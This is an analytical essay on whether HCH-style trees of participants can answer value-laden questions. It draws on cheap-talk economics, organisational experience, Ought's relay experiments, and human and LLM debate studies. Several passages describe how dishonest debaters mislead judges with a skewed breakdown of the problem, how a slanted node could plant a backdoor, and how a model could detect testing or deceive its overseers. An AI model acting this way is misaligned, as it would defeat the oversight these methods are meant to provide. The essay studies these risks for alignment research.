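If two experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does no better consulting both than consulting the less biased one alone. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the experts have biases of 0.025 and 0.111, and the loss in an equilibrium with four intervals is about 0.025. The less biased expert alone could have reduced the loss to 0.008. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps unless both biases are extreme. Together they can reveal the exact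 truth over part of the range, even when neither would have conveyed any information alone.

Participants in a tree usually can't hear each other, so a different remark by Krishna and Morgan may be more relevant. They observe that a decision-maker would surely benefit from a second expert if neither expert knew about the other. Experts with different slants draw their boundaries in different places, so the two reports together narrow down $\theta$. This wouldn't work with two copies of one person, who would draw the same boundaries and give the same reply.

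A parent could also threaten to punish disagreement. In an example from Ambrus and colleagues, two intermediaries have slants of 0.8, so large that either one alone in a chain would destroy a two-message report. If both receive the report and pass it on separately, it can survive, because the decision-maker responds to contradictory messages by choosing 0, which both intermediaries hate. But this only works if the decision-maker believes, on hearing a contradiction, that the right share is 0, and an honest mistake would also produce a contradiction. Wolitzky explains that if the question has a single dimension, each sender is occasionally mistaken, and the slants are large enough, no equilibrium of this kind reveals everything.

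Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that when a question has more than one dimension and there is more than one sender, full revelation is generally possible, however far apart the parties' aims are. Suppose the parent has to set budgets for both the falls programme and an asthma programme. Dana wants to overspend on falls but agrees with the parent about asthma, while Eli wants to overspend on asthma but agrees about falls. The parent asks Dana about asthma and Eli about falls. Neither gains by lying, because each one's answer affects only the budget on which they agree with the parent. If Dana had wanted to overspend on both, the parent could have asked her about a combination of the two budgets that her slant doesn't affect.

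*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested this idea in laboratory games with two senders and two dimensions, each with two possible values. Receivers did get more information from two senders. The amount depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on a given dimension, and on how many messages were available.

Battaglini's construction works only if the parent knows which way each participant leans and the participants lean in different directions. Copies of one person don't meet the second condition. The city's fixed health budget creates a further problem. If the two programmes draw on the same money, Dana can understate the need for asthma care to leave more for falls. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Ambrus and Takahashi that, under limits of this general kind, full revelation fails if the senders occasionally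 make mistakes. Some information would presumably still get through, but Wolitzky notes that there has been little work on how much.

### When every parent trusts the reply

The definition of HCH doesn't require a parent to suspect a reply. Suppose instead that everyone takes replies at face value and each participant adds 0.05 to the share before reporting it. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from the cheap-talk literature. Over six levels the additions total 0.30, so if the right share is 0.40, the root receives 0.70. The expected squared loss is 0.09, or 0.072 if reports are capped at 1. Having no report at all would give a similar loss, 0.083.

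In the strategic chain, the loss is 0.016 after the first step and doesn't grow after that. With trust, the loss starts smaller but grows with each level. It is 0.0025 after one level, 0.01 after two, and 0.0225 after three, when it exceeds the strategic chain's loss.

Slants in random directions do less harm. If each of six participants is equally likely to add or subtract 0.05, the standard deviation of the total is

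$$0.05\sqrt{6} \approx 0.12,$$

and the expected loss is 0.015. Branching helps as well. If every parent takes a plain average of five replies before adding their own slant, most of the random slants cancel and the standard deviation at the root falls to about 0.025. Slants in the same direction still add up to 0.30, however many branches the tree has. On these figures, a pool that disagrees in all directions is much less dangerous than one with a common lean.

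Whether a shared lean accumulates depends on why people slant their replies. If six participants all want $\theta + 0.05$, and all know this, the first one adds 0.05 and the others have no reason to add more. Copies of one person with agent-neutral values all want the same outcome, so they can report honestly to each other, and the city receives an answer that is off by 0.05 at any depth. The total reaches 0.30 only if each participant wrongly believes the reply from below is neutral, or if each wants a little more than the person above does. The second case is natural when people have agent-relative aims, such as making their own branch look important.

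### Which assumptions fit HCH?

The model assumes that the participant knows how the parent will use the answer, which is often false in a large tree. Someone who counts ambulance calls for falls may not know whether a high number will help the falls programme, by showing a need, or hurt it, by suggesting that existing prevention doesn't work. If they think a higher number has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of hurting, a slant of 0.05 shrinks to an effective 0.01. Seven messages then get through instead of three, and the parent's loss falls from 0.016 to 0.003. But participants often need context to answer well, and they can use the same context to work out which way to slant the answer.

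These models also assume that everyone knows everyone else's bias and what each message means in equilibrium. Participants in a mixed pool probably wouldn't know either at first. In iterated amplification, people might learn over thousands of questions that a model's estimates run high, and begin to adjust for it. It is unclear whether such habits would settle into anything like Crawford and Sobel's intervals.

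Some replies can be checked, so they aren't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. The number of ambulance calls is close to the no-lying end because another participant can recount them, while how much weight to give a child's hospital stay is close to the cheap-talk end. Even where lying is impossible, a participant can leave out the fact that most of the benefit goes to two wealthy districts. A parent who had asked about districts could treat silence as a warning, but a parent who hadn't thought of them wouldn't notice the omission.

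Copies in the pure form of HCH have no reputation to protect, because each handles one question and has no past record. Hired workers do have reputations, but reputation can itself distort reports. Krishna and Morgan cite work by Ottaviani and Sorensen in which experts who speak one after another and want to be seen to be right may neglect their own information.

Finally, the model leaves out any dislike of lying, which could matter a great deal at the bottom of the tree. Suppose one of the 15,625 bottom-level participants in the city tree can move the final share by 1/15,625. With a slant of 0.05, a lie would reduce their loss by about 0.000006. A participant who controlled the whole share could reduce their loss by 0.0025, almost 400 times as much. Even a faint reluctance to lie should keep most people honest about a single ambulance record. It will restrain participants less near the root,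 where they can see what is at stake and one reply can move a large part of the budget.

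## What do organisations and experiments with divided work show?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in August 2022 that offices and companies have already tried something like HCH, and that it usually goes badly. He described HCH as a bureaucracy without end, in which each worker gets a problem, has little time for it, and passes parts of it to others who have just as little. Defenders of HCH tend to reply that nobody in it plays office politics, because everyone is trying to help. Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too. (He presented all this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered views were usually kinder.)

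Wentworth's best examples involve just two people, each lacking what the other knows. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, for instance, and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen product designers who could also write code do far better than a designer and an engineer working as a pair. People have had good reasons to fix this problem for centuries, but he knew of no general fix. In his view, coordination and good interfaces between people are scarce even when everyone means well.

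An engineer in the same discussion agreed, saying from experience that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. Someone else objected that groups achieve things individuals can't, and that companies keep hiring. Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on a production line. But solving alignment this way means dividing very many sub-problems, and a single one that people can't divide could spoil the result.

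### Do conflicting interests cause the waste?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, thought Wentworth had generalised too quickly from human organisations to HCH, which could differ from them in two ways. Real people have different interests and values, he wrote, even when most of them consciously mean to help. They are also expensive, so an organisation can't keep adding coordinators until coordination is no longer scarce.

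Dai took the first point from economics. Economists have models of why large firms exist, why monopolies do harm and where organisations waste effort, and nearly all of these assume that participants want different things. Dai argued that if they all wanted the same thing, most of the waste in the models would vanish, and it would be unclear why people join large firms instead of selling their work to each other as contractors. He accepted that economists might be wrong about real firms, but wanted an argument for that.

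The best-known model of this kind is in Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Several people work together, and nobody can see how hard any one of them works. They can see only their joint output, so each person's share of it can depend only on the total. Holmström proved that if the shares always add up to the whole output, no rule for dividing it gets everyone to work as hard as would be best for the group.

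The proof is short when the rule is smooth. Let $e_i$ be person $i$'s effort and $c_i(e_i)$ what it costs them. A selfish person works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings them:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i).$$

The group does best if each person works until the cost of a little more effort equals the output it adds, $\partial x/\partial e_i = c_i'(e_i)$. A person's own best choice meets this condition only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning that they receive the full value of any extra output. But the shares add up to $x$, so their slopes add up to 1, and two or more people can't each have a slope of 1.

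Suppose five people divide the output equally, each unit of effort adds one unit of output, and effort $e$ costs the person making it $e^2/2$. The group does best when each person's effort is 1, but each receives only a fifth of what they add and so stops at 0.2. Together they get 36 per cent of the possible net benefit. Holmström's model assumes selfish workers, but the example extends easily to people who also care about each other. The table shows how the group's share of the possible net benefit depends on the weight each person gives their colleagues' benefit relative to their own.

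| Weight on colleagues' benefit | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 77% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dai is right about models like this one. The waste disappears when everyone cares about the whole, and most of it disappears well before that. The kind of values people have also matters. Copies of one person would still waste effort if each disliked its own work and cared little about anyone else's, because dislike of one's own effort is an agent-relative value.

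Holmström also described a remedy in which an outsider promises to give the group its entire output if the output reaches the target, and to keep all of it otherwise. In the example, anyone who worked less would leave the group with nothing, so everyone can do their full share, confident that the others will. A developer could try to pay a hired tree this way, but would have to recognise a good final answer to know when to pay, and a city that could recognise a good health budget would have much less need of the tree.

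### Credit among people who agree

Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thought organisations were limited mostly by the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out how much each contribution helped or harmed the result. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but Wentworth thought it was at least as much a problem of information, because people who share a goal still have to find out which work is worth doing. Prices, for example, would help even completely unselfish people decide where to send steel.

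Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house one dollar for every "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. After that they spent less time negotiating, and nobody had to enforce rules. The price let each person see, without a long conversation, how much their plans would burden the others. It wasn't meant to stop cheating, since the housemates already trusted each other to report their risks honestly.

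Dai didn't dispute this. He replied that people with different aims have a reason to misstate their price, so some trades that would benefit both sides don't happen. He also thought that detailed and tedious work was less of an obstacle for HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour. He asked why shared aims and unlimited labour together wouldn't be enough, and how anyone could tell from organisations that have neither.

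Wentworth answered that people's aims come close to agreeing in some organisations. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to grab credit, yet they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is useful evidence that such problems remain when aims roughly agree, though it rests on one person's impression of his colleagues. To learn how much worse the problems would have been with less agreement, someone would need to compare similar organisations with different degrees of agreement.

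Disagreement about values adds a difficulty to credit assignment that neither of them mentioned. Suppose the city funds the falls programme and it turns out as everyone predicted. Ben will credit the participants who recommended it. Ann will blame whichever of them let through a programme she considers unfair. They agree about what each participant did and what resulted, but not about who did well. If a developer trains a model on their verdicts, the training will both reward and penalise the same reply.

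### Selection without bad intentions

Wentworth's second argument doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A participant far down the tree might ignore the question and reply that the asker urgently needs to hear something else, with a stirring argument attached. If the argument is persuasive enough, each participant above will pass it up. A large tree will produce many such messages, and those that reach the top will be the ones people find hardest not to pass on, whether or not they are true.

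This selection can be strong. In the city tree, six people, including the one at the root, must accept a message from the bottom level for it to get through. If each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, it gets through 53 per cent of the time, but if each has a 30 per cent chance, it gets through only 0.07 per cent of the time. Tripling the chance of acceptance at each step therefore makes a message 729 times as likely to get through.

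This is one of the few places where a mixed pool looks safer than a uniform one. The figures assume six people who react independently. In a tree of copies, an argument that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, so an argument that persuades 30 per cent of people has roughly a 30 per cent chance of reaching the top, depending on whom the designer copied. But a mixed pool also stops true and important messages that only some people find convincing.

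Wentworth expected people who knew about this danger to watch for it, and did not think it would cripple a society of copies of himself. He also suspected that most people are too optimistic about how well an organisation of their own copies would run. He thought experiments would help, because a failed prediction can stop a persuasive claim. In the city tree, experiments could test claims about the number of falls, but they could not refute a participant's view of how much a fall matters.

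Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, mostly sided with Dai. He pointed out that a developer who puts one model in every node has to work out a good way of cooperating only once, while a human organisation has to teach it to each new employee. Wentworth accepted this and said that someone should test it on people first. Shah also expected less politics among identical participants. By the end the two had moved closer together. Shah thought that many copies of himself would do much better than one, and Wentworth thought the same of a small team of his own copies.

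Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, gave a related warning in an interview with the AI alignment podcast host Filan. She didn't take the dismal state of political debates as strong evidence against debate between AI systems, because people have hardly tried to design debates that favour the truth. Developers can also do things with a model that nobody can do with a person, such as saving a copy of it and questioning that copy later.

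### Ought's experiments with puzzles and arguments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested divided work directly in about 2019. In relay programming, a group worked on a mathematical programming puzzle like those published by Project Euler. Each person in turn spent a few minutes with the puzzle and any earlier notes in a shared document, added their own notes and left. If people could break the puzzle into small pieces with little extra work, a long enough line of them should have solved it.

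According to a participant whose account Wentworth passed on, the notes were mostly useless. People spent their few minutes catching up, repeated each other's work and made little lasting progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth says Ought's own account broadly matches this.

Shah had predicted this before anyone played. He expected one of the puzzles to take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, which meant over 250 hours of work, or over 1,500 people at ten minutes each. For easier puzzles, he thought it plausible that the fifth person would work out the answer and ignore the first four. He would have been much more hopeful if each person had had 30 minutes.

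Everyone in the relay wanted a correct answer, which they could all recognise, so value disagreement can't explain the failure. Wentworth is right that shared aims don't make divided work easy. But each person in a relay has to continue from the previous person's muddled work, while a parent in a tree can ask a clear question and read the reply. The relay participants also had only a few minutes each, far less than the day per person that Christiano had in mind when he guessed what a small tree could do.

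Ought's work on factored evaluation was closer to a tree. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with sound and unsound structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and judged whether it held up. The group could tell some bad arguments from good ones, because an argument for a false claim often needed an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought considered the method brittle even for short arguments.

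The brittleness follows from the structure. Suppose an argument has five sound steps, the group rejects it if anyone rejects a step, and each person wrongly rejects a sound step one time in five. The group then accepts the argument only $0.8^5$, or 33 per cent, of the time. Some of those rejections will be mistakes. Others will come from people who want more evidence before they call a step sound. These people differ in their standards, not in their beliefs about the film, much as Ann and Ben differ over how much benefit is enough. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish mistakes from differences in standards.

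Wentworth says Christiano told him in 2019 that he would return to more basic research if Ought's experiments failed, and that by 2022 Christiano mostly had. Ought spent longer on the idea, using better interfaces and some machine learning, and later built Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had much better results with a task that divides easily. A program cut a book into passages, a version of GPT-3 summarised each one, and the same model then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. At each level, the model learned from example summaries written by paid labellers and from their choices between its own attempts, so nobody had to read the whole book to train it.

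Wu and colleagues had two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Five per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a summary written by a person, and another 15 per cent scored 5. This was impressive in 2021. Later models could take in an entire book at once, which removed much of the practical need for the tree.

The program decided how to divide each book, so labellers couldn't express their values by choosing sub-questions, but they could by choosing what to leave out. For example, one reader of a family saga will want the summary to include the inheritance, while another will want the marriage. When the two labellers compared model-written summaries of the same book, they agreed on which was better nearly 80 per cent of the time. If each labeller independently picks the more popular summary with the same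 probability, that probability is about 89 per cent, so a labeller picks the less popular one roughly one time in nine.

It is unclear how much of that disagreement comes from different priorities, because a tired labeller can lower the agreement rate just as one with unusual priorities can. Asking each labeller to repeat some comparisons a week later would help separate the two, since careless answers should change and those based on settled priorities should not.

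Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the reasons for such disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of people who compare replies from language models. They sorted the causes into ten kinds within four groups: unclear tasks, the style of the reply, whether the model should have refused to help, and errors. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear tasks and style. Whether to refuse is often a question of values. A liking for short answers is also a preference, but not the kind that would normally decide a health budget. The rate at which raters disagree is therefore a poor estimate of how often their values differ. It will probably overstate value disagreement on everyday requests, and it could understate it on questions like the city's, where values are the main difficulty.

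### Debaters with opposite aims

Researchers at OpenAI deliberately gave participants conflicting aims in their debate experiments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their work from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a worse answer and could say anything. One problem was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

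The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The team planned to collect many judgements and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no debate, but gave this up, partly because the workers rushed. But even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, and could question the debaters, were not reliable. The team then aimed for a format in which judges would find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

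The dishonest debaters could win by dodging questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or using vague words and deciding later what they had meant. The tactic that matters most for a tree was to break the problem down in the wrong way and then make only true claims about the parts. The judge could check every claim, find nothing wrong and still reach the wrong conclusion. A participant near the root of the city tree could do the same by choosing the sub-questions. Everyone below could answer them honestly, so checking the replies for truth wouldn't catch it.

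Barnes and colleagues responded by changing the rules. Both debaters now had to make a positive case, so that the honest one wasn't left attacking a framework chosen by the other. The debate then narrowed, round by round, to one disputed claim. A debater could also question several copies of the opponent that weren't allowed to communicate with each other. (Human debaters could only approximate this, for instance by playing in teams of two.) A debater who kept changing what a word meant would be caught when the copies gave different answers. The team thought this helped in practice, but they hadn't yet solved the case where an argument is so large that the honest debater can't find a mistake they know it contains.

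Separate questioning works against people who make up their story as they go along, but it would have little effect on a sincere value disagreement. If Dana thinks that preventing a fall among older residents matters more than preventing a child's asthma attack, ten copies of Dana will agree, and questioning them separately won't reveal an inconsistency. The experiments also used physics questions with known correct answers. They show that a debater with an opposite aim can mislead an attentive judge, which is a reason to worry about less extreme slants, but they don't measure what happens when both debaters believe what they are saying.

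Later experiments with language models as debaters gave mixed results. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, note that most successes came from tests where the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. When judges had the same material but were less capable than the debaters, debate sometimes did worse than having the judge answer alone.

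### Working towards agreement

Jiang and colleagues replaced competitive debate with cooperation. Two models that have given different answers read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they continue until they agree or run out of turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after an ordinary debate.

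In their analysis there are three ways for a discussion to end. Both models may settle on the correct answer, both may settle on the wrong one, or they may remain divided. The judge almost always accepts an answer that both models support. Suppose they agree correctly half the time, agree wrongly a fifth of the time, and otherwise leave a judge who can only guess. The judge will be right with probability

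$$0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.65,$$

or 65 per cent of the time. A debate that never ends in agreement would leave the same judge at 50 per cent. The gain comes almost entirely from discussions in which one model persuades the other of the truth.

Jiang and colleagues assume that each question has a correct answer and that both models want to find it and reason reliably. Their result therefore concerns disagreements of fact and skill. If Ann and Ben used the method on the falls programme, they would quickly find their crux, which is whether open enrolment is enough to make a programme fair. They would then help the city most by stopping and reporting it. If one of them gave way instead, a judge who trusts agreement would pass the answer on and never learn that they had disagreed.

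Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, studied that situation with questions that have no answer key. They collected 3,272 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded, then discussed them in pairs. Each model chose one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. If the two verdicts differed, each model read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to change their verdicts if they saw reason to, but not just to agree.

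GPT and Claude agreed at once on 66.1 per cent of the cases, agreed after discussion on another 24.5 per cent, and never agreed on 9.4 per cent. For GPT and Gemini, the figures were 53.6, 29.0 and 17.4 per cent. Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2 per cent of its cases with GPT, while GPT changed its verdict in 0.6 per cent, or six cases out of 1,000. So at least 284 of the 290 agreements they reached through discussion ended with GPT's initial verdict, as did at least 214 of the 245 between GPT and Claude.

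The models differed in the values they appealed to, not only in how they read the facts. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT appealed more to personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to constructive dialogue and empathy. GPT also cleared the writer far more often, in about four-fifths of cases. Gemini cleared the writer in about half and blamed the writer in about a third. When the two models agreed on the verdict, their explanations shared more values. The labels describe what a model wrote, and it might have reached its verdict in some other way.

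If a parent in a tree asked GPT and Gemini to discuss a question before replying, the parent would nearly always get either GPT's answer or no answer, and would probably take any agreement as a sign of quality. GPT's answer would prevail because GPT changed its position less readily, and the figures give no evidence that its values were better.

The order of speaking also mattered. In other runs the models spoke in turn, so later ones saw what earlier ones had said in the same round. GPT and Gemini were much more likely than Claude to go along with what they had read. GPT therefore tended to keep a position it had already stated, but to adopt the positions of others when it hadn't yet stated one. A participant in HCH usually reads the replies from below before writing anything, so it is in the second situation. A designer could ask it to record its own view first, at least on questions of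 value.

Even copies of a single model may not behave identically. On the same cases, GPT cleared the writer 78.8 per cent of the time in its first round against Claude and 84.9 per cent of the time in its first round against Gemini, before it had seen the other model's verdict.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied participants' values inside a recursive tree. One reason is the number of people required. Barnes told Filan that testing a 30-node tree takes 30 people, because participants must not know what the others have seen, while a debate takes only two debaters and a judge. Another reason is that researchers first wanted to know whether divided work could succeed at all, and puzzles with clear answers are the natural place to start.

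An experiment that filled the gap could use a question like the city's. Each participant would first answer the whole question alone, with all the evidence, and make some simple trade-offs, such as how many prevented falls are worth one child's hospital stay. The experimenters would then build three kinds of tree:

- one whose participants all weigh outcomes as the asker does;
- one whose participants agree with each other but not with the asker;
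- one with a mixture.

People in all three trees would need similar skill and the same sources. The trees should also answer some purely factual questions, because a mixed tree that did worse on those too would have a problem other than disagreement about values. The main measurements would be how far each tree's answer is from the one the asker would give after seeing all the evidence, and how many participants would reject the tree's answer.

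Two further changes would test the theory of slanted reports. The experimenters could tell only some participants how the root will use their replies. They could also compare shallow trees with deep ones to see whether a shared lean builds up with depth while mixed leans cancel out.

An experiment with small trees needs a manageable number of people. Splitting the decision on the falls programme between two randomly chosen participants raised the chance of a yes from 33 to 44 per cent. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm) takes about 300 divided and 300 undivided decisions. If each divided decision uses a root and two participants, the divided decisions need about 900 people. If the root asks five sub-questions and each of those leads to five more, they need about 9,300.

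Using language models would make this cheap, and a developer might prefer them anyway, since models will eventually fill the nodes. The experimenters could give each model different priorities and run thousands of trees. They would have to measure those priorities again after each exchange, though, because a model that gives way as readily as Gemini did would make a mixed tree uniform during the test.

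## Can careful selection of participants remove the problem?

Careful selection can make slanted answers rare, but somebody still has to decide which values to select for, and very similar participants tend to miss the same mistakes.

The case for selection is that HCH needs very few people. The developer needs them only as examples for a model to imitate, so a small team might be enough, and the original HCH copies just one person. The developer can therefore look for one adult in a million and spend months examining the candidate. An employer recruiting a different person for each of the city tree's 19,531 nodes from the same million adults would have to accept about one in 50.

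Suppose people's reliability follows a bell curve, and the best available test has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The employer's recruits would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in reliability. If the developer took only the highest scorer, that person would on average be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. That is a large improvement, but there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that this person wasn't in the most reliable sixth of the population.

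Hubinger noted that HCH's alignment probably depends heavily on who is in it, and also on the policy those people follow, meaning how they turn questions into answers. He hoped that a designer who controls what they do could keep HCH guided by their judgment, instead of letting messages spread because they are catchy. He accepted that people might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

He also noted that only the people who supply training data need to be good at breaking hard tasks into easier ones. That helps, but the developer still has to select those people for this skill as well as for character. If one adult in 1,000 has the skill, one in 1,000 has the character, and the two are unrelated, a city of a million adults contains about one person with both.

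### How many slanted answers would get through?

Suppose a developer uses a large pool, with a different person at every node, and only one participant in 1,000 would slant an answer. The tree then holds about 20 such people, and the chance that it holds none is roughly one in 300 million. But a path from the root to the bottom has only seven nodes, and the chance that everyone on it is honest is

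$$0.999^7 \approx 99.3\%.$$

Which figure matters depends on whether the risk is losing a true warning or letting in a false one. Suppose a participant on the bottom level finds a record showing that one programme has injured patients. The warning reaches the root if that participant and the six above are all honest, and the chance of that is 99.3 per cent. But suppose instead that all the programmes are safe, participants pass on every warning they hear, and the root drops any programme it is warned about. Any of the 20 slanters could then get a programme they dislike dropped by inventing an injury.

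The total also matters when a single bad contribution can ruin the result. If the tree were writing software to dispatch the city's ambulances, each of the 20 might be able to leave a backdoor. For a 99 per cent chance that nobody in the tree would do this, the rate of slanters would have to be about one in two million.

If the root wants an average, the figure for a single path is the better guide. About 0.7 per cent of the bottom-level replies would pass through somebody who slants, which would usually have little effect on the average. The exception is when a slanter sits near the top. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the root is one, and about a 1 in 200 chance that at least one of the five participants directly below it is.

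Computer scientists have shown that a suitable design can make the total number of failures unimportant. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (2012) proves this for trees of logic gates, which combine yes-or-no inputs. A gate short-circuits when it just repeats one of its inputs. A designer can convert any such tree into a larger one that still gives the right answer if at most slightly under a tenth of the gates on each path fail in this way. This holds even with thousands of failures in the worst possible places.

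The city's tree fails this condition whenever it contains a slanter, because one bad node in seven is already 14 per cent. To meet it, the tree would need longer paths and much planned repetition. A participant can also do more damage than a short-circuited gate, by reporting something that nobody below said.

### One copied person or a pool

A developer would probably train a model on far fewer people than the tree has nodes. The table uses the same rate of one slanter per 1,000 people and gives each person in the pool an equal share of the nodes.

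| People copied | Chance that none would slant | Slanting nodes, if there are any | Paths then free of slanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 19,531 | 0% |
| 50 | 95% | about 400 | about 87% |
| 19,531 | almost 0 | about 20 | 99.3% |

The expected number of slanting nodes is about 20 in every row. A large pool will almost certainly produce a small number of slanting nodes, whereas copying one person will probably produce none but could make every node slant. Copying is better for the ambulance software, because a single slanting node could be enough to ruin it. It may be worse for calculating an average, because the large pool's result would rarely be far wrong.

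The top row looks better than it is, though, because deliberate slanting is only one kind of fault. Anyone the developer copies will have some blind spots. If the copied person has never looked after an elderly relative, it may not occur to any of the 19,531 nodes to ask how many carers injure their backs lifting people who have fallen. Somebody in a pool would probably think of it.

Copying one person doesn't remove disagreement completely. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that an AI system will predict that person only imperfectly. If it can't determine the person's favourite colour, it may answer blue at one node and green at another. She described a tree built this way as a collaboration among clones with slightly different personalities, drawn from the range that the system's predictions allow.

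Her mathematical example applies to the falls programme. Suppose Bob would say yes to exactly one of two questions, whether the benefit is enough and whether it is fairly shared, but the system can't determine which. It can still predict that he would reject the programme. Yet if separate nodes predict his two answers, each predicts yes half the time, and both predict yes a quarter of the time. The tree can then approve a programme that Bob, the only person in it, would certainly reject.

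Taylor suggested taking several samples of an answer and using the most common one, to stop local errors from spreading. That would work for many mistakes, but it can backfire here. If approval requires all three conditions and Bob would reject exactly one of them, with each equally likely, then any given condition passes two-thirds of the time. Without voting, the chance of approval is 8 in 27, as with List and Pettit's three workers. If every node takes the majority of many samples, approval is almost certain.

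Taylor still thought people should be able to work with slightly different clones of themselves, and that the differences would be small if the system knew a lot about the person. She later called her picture of how accurately a system could predict a person "pretty sketchy". A developer can also ask Bob about fairness and show his answer to every node. This works for any question somebody thinks to ask him in advance.

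### What can a selection test measure?

A developer can easily find out what candidates say they value, but it is much harder to find out what they would do when a question is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, or someone is trying hard to persuade them. For example, a candidate who divides a practice budget sensibly may behave differently when the real budget could close a relative's clinic.

*Human safety problem*, a wiki page, quotes Wei Dai's suggestion that researchers think of a human as "a really badly designed AI". In this analogy, nobody understands the AI's design, it is confused about its own values, and it counts as safe only because it has passed tests on a narrow range of situations. HCH could quickly leave that range by asking a person's copies questions nobody has ever faced. One researcher replied to Dai that the analogy is weaker than it looks because people can notice when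 a situation is strange and reason more carefully, even though their quick judgments there would often be terrible. This suggests testing whether candidates slow down and admit uncertainty, as well as whether they answer correctly.

Some dangerous people would do well on an ordinary test of character. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* identifies malevolence and ideological fanaticism as traits that may persist even after much careful thought. It lists several signs of fanaticism, including support for a strong central authority, readiness to use violence, and a vision of a perfect future that justifies extreme measures now. A fanatic can be sincere and make great personal sacrifices, so a developer who tests only for honesty and generosity might rate them highly. The essay treats ordinary selfishness as a smaller concern, because most people care at least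 a little about others, including animals.

Several tests can be much better than one. Suppose one applicant in 100 would slant an important answer, and each test catches 90 per cent of these people but wrongly rejects 20 per cent of everyone else. Among applicants who pass one test, about one in 800 would slant the answer. Among those who pass five independent tests, the rate would be about one in three million, which is low enough even for the ambulance software. About a third of the honest applicants would remain.

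But the tests won't be independent if some people have learned to hide what they want. Suppose one slanter in 100 can fool every test. The share of slanters in the pool then falls to about one in 4,600 after three tests, but rises with further tests, because they keep rejecting honest applicants and never catch the slanters who can fool them. At one in 4,600, the city's tree would contain about four slanters.

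Proving that a rate is low takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is slanted, a developer needs about 3,000 test answers with none slanted. For a rate below one in two million, the developer needs about six million. That is too many for a person to answer, but a model that imitates the person could do it. The model is worth testing anyway, because it will fill the nodes and may not copy even a good candidate faithfully. A perfect record is less reassuring, though, if the model can tell that it is being tested. Hubinger proposes that a person working with an earlier version of the model look inside each new version for signs of deception.

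How candidates behave when the stakes are high remains the hardest thing to test, since a developer can't safely give them a real chance to change the world and see what they do. Joe Collman has argued that better judges would only delay the failure.

### Whose values should a developer select?

Even with a perfect test, a developer would have to decide who should pass. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that human preferences aren't obviously the right target, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Few people would object to excluding sadists, but it is harder to say whether the developer should exclude Ann for caring how benefits are spread across districts, or Ben for not caring enough about it.

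One response is that this isn't the developer's job. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano said it is good to try to decouple alignment techniques from decisions about values and preference aggregation (combining many people's preferences into one). He called this view "surprisingly controversial" and listed it among the ideas he had yet to write up.

The argument for postponing the choice of participants is that a method that faithfully imitates one person would presumably work for another, so researchers can develop it without choosing between them. If they had to wait until everyone agreed about fairness, they would never start. They also have no special authority to settle such questions, and with a method that works for any participant, they can leave the choice to a council, a court or an electorate.

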